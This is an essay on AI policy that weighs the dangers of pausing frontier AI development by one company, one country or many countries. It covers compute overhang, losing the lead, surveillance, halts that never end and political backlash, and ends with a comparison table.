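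Neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted to slow down. According to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. Chinese officials dismissed the proposals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of confrontation and malicious competition. But Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, so Beijing had some reason to suspect a plan to keep China behind. China's reaction is discouraging, but it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer to slow down on equal terms.

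Holding back may be the better choice even when a rival will probably carry on. Carlsmith gives an example with invented numbers, in which a country that rushes to build superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing human extinction. If the country holds back, the risk is 60% if its rival builds superintelligence first, and eventually 10% if the rival also holds back. Counting only the risk of extinction, holding back is better if there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will do the same. A country that also cares who ends up in charge would want a higher chance than that, while one that could start again on seeing its rival carry on could accept a lower one.

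Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause of this kind for a single company, in reply to Alexander's criticism of "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that AI companies should stop now whatever the others do. The company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. It would risk only the part of its lead that it lost while waiting to see whether others followed. It could also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

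Irving thinks a promise to pause if others do may be harder to get than a pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A company that had paused would have a similar problem deciding whether to resume, because its rivals might say they were considering a pause for as long as it suited them.

An international agreement removes most of this danger but not all of it, since somebody will probably stay outside or cheat. Carlsmith calculates that if the leaders stop and methods keep improving at the usual rate, a developer with a tenth of their compute will reach their level in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. That rate is uncertain, and across its plausible range the first developer could catch up anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years after the halt begins. Outsiders might improve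 more slowly with no leader to copy, or faster if AI did more of their research.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Companies could use the time to make those models more reliable and help repair critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

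Which of them is right depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find without watching what anybody does at home. But if a dangerous run takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every eight months, it would take 12,500 chips after two years, about 550 after five and only three after ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause and chips would probably improve too. If they are roughly right, Hendrycks's pause could work for several years with inspections of large data centres, while a pause of several decades might well need something like what Hodak fears.

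To stop AI methods from improving, governments would have to police research, which can happen on a whiteboard. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing such research would be much more frightening than inspecting chips. He expects that a large group of countries could hold off the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he is much less hopeful that they could do so for decades.

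Belrose objects to a worldwide pause even if it works. She thinks the global institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. She also fears that participating countries would be tempted to attack those that refused, to stop their research before it got too far.

An ordinary national regulator is much less worrying. As Carlsmith points out, America's aviation regulator can ground an unsafe plane without building planes, and airlines can still choose among several manufacturers. An AI regulator could likewise approve or reject models that competing companies build. Carlsmith worries more about governments merging all advanced AI work into one project, or one country using AI to gain enough military power to impose limits on everyone else. He accepts that an unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with far too much power, and that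 a slowdown would give people time to guard against that. Countries could reduce the danger by dividing oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire on a set date.

### A halt that never ends

An expiry date would also ease the fear that a temporary halt will become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid AI progress depends on huge investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away. They would be slow to come back, and AI would then advance only as fast as chips improve. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive today will die anyway.

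This objection is hard to combine with the one about compute overhang. If investors flee, companies will buy fewer chips, so little unused compute will build up to fuel a sudden jump. A pause could lead to a sudden jump or to a long winter, but it is unlikely to cause the worst form of both.

Temporary restrictions sometimes last. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. A pause on AI training could also last if the law allowed training to resume only once someone had proved that the next model was safe, since nobody knows how to prove that. An overhang could make officials even more reluctant to end the pause, because the longer they wait, the larger the jump in capability they have to permit.

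Katja Grace thinks people worry far too much about overregulating AI or halting it permanently. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that the danger of too much regulation is "minuscule" beside that of too little, and that AI is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as useful as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also asks why the present generation should sacrifice so much to keep later generations from making the decision.

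I think Grace is mostly right about permanence. Germany could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, but nothing else does what advanced AI would do, and any country able to end a worldwide halt could choose to do so. Her comparison of the stakes is also convincing for anyone who cares about future generations. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, a halt that lasted ten years too long would add about one percentage point of existential risk from other causes, while halving a 20% risk from AI would remove ten points. People who count only those alive today would consider the ten-year delay much worse.

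Grace's argument is weaker for badly drawn rules. She expects most of them to slow AI by accident, which she counts as the same minor problem as regulating too much, but some of Belrose's examples are different. If a rule defines a frontier model by its number of parameters, a company can build a smaller model that uses its parameters more efficiently, and the rule slows nothing. If officials have to approve safety research in case it also improves capabilities, they may delay the protective work that the slowdown was meant to allow. Restricting the wrong thing can therefore leave people in more danger than before, which is a more serious problem than losing some benefits by regulating too broadly.

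### Acting before people can see why

People who win a restriction too early may find it harder to win the next one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance that everybody could die "in the immediate future". Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. Suppose Decker is right, and a government halts AI in 2027 because of warnings like Coxon's. By 2030 many voters would think the halt was a mistake, even if the real danger is due in 2032. OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2 had a similar effect on a small scale.

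Carlsmith lists backlash and political polarisation among the ways restraint could do harm without making AI safer. Belrose predicted that the question of when to lift a pause would become part of the culture war and have almost nothing to do with the state of safety research.

Waiting until everybody can see the danger is risky because the first clear evidence may be a catastrophe. Waiting can also lead to cruder rules. Hendrycks said at the DealBook Summit that he used to favour narrow technical regulation, but that AI companies had blocked it for years, so now "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

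Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe will threaten either soon or several years from now, and only a restriction in force at the time can prevent it. A government that has never restricted AI has an 80% chance of acting on a later warning, but one that has already imposed a restriction that seemed pointless has a 40% chance. Restricting AI early is then the better choice only if the chance that the danger comes soon is above about 29%. If the early restriction damages trust much less, so that the government still has a 70% chance of acting on the later warning, the threshold falls to about 9%.

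Supporters of restraint therefore have good reason to care how people will see a restriction if nothing happens. Legislators could pass a law early that takes effect only when independent evaluators find an agreed sign of danger. felipecalerof recommends preparing restrictions in advance and adjusting them as evidence emerges. Legislators would be asking voters to accept a precaution, which is easier to defend afterwards than a prediction. But the sign might not appear early enough to leave time to act.

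### One company, one country or many

These dangers vary a great deal with who is slowing down.

| Danger | One company pauses | One country limits its companies | Many countries agree and verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhang | Small, because rivals keep training | Moderate if chip purchases continue | Large, unless the agreement covers chips |
| Loss of the lead | Likely within months | Likely within about a year if others carry on | Mainly through cheating or countries that stay out |
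| Surveillance and concentrated power | Almost none | Limited, if the regulator builds no AI itself | Serious, especially after several years |
| A halt that never ends | Unlikely, since the company can resume | Possible, because laws are hard to repeal | Possible, though a major power could leave |
| Lost credibility | Mostly the company's own | Could make the next law harder to pass | Could make another agreement harder to reach |

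A company that pauses alone risks little except falling behind, and it can limit that risk by keeping the pause short. An international agreement largely removes that risk, but its members need more intrusive checks the longer it lasts.

National limits are hard to time. If a country keeps its limits for longer than its lead lasts, a foreign developer takes the lead. If it lifts them just before that happens, its companies will have a stock of unused chips and a rival close behind, so they will want to use the chips as fast as they can.
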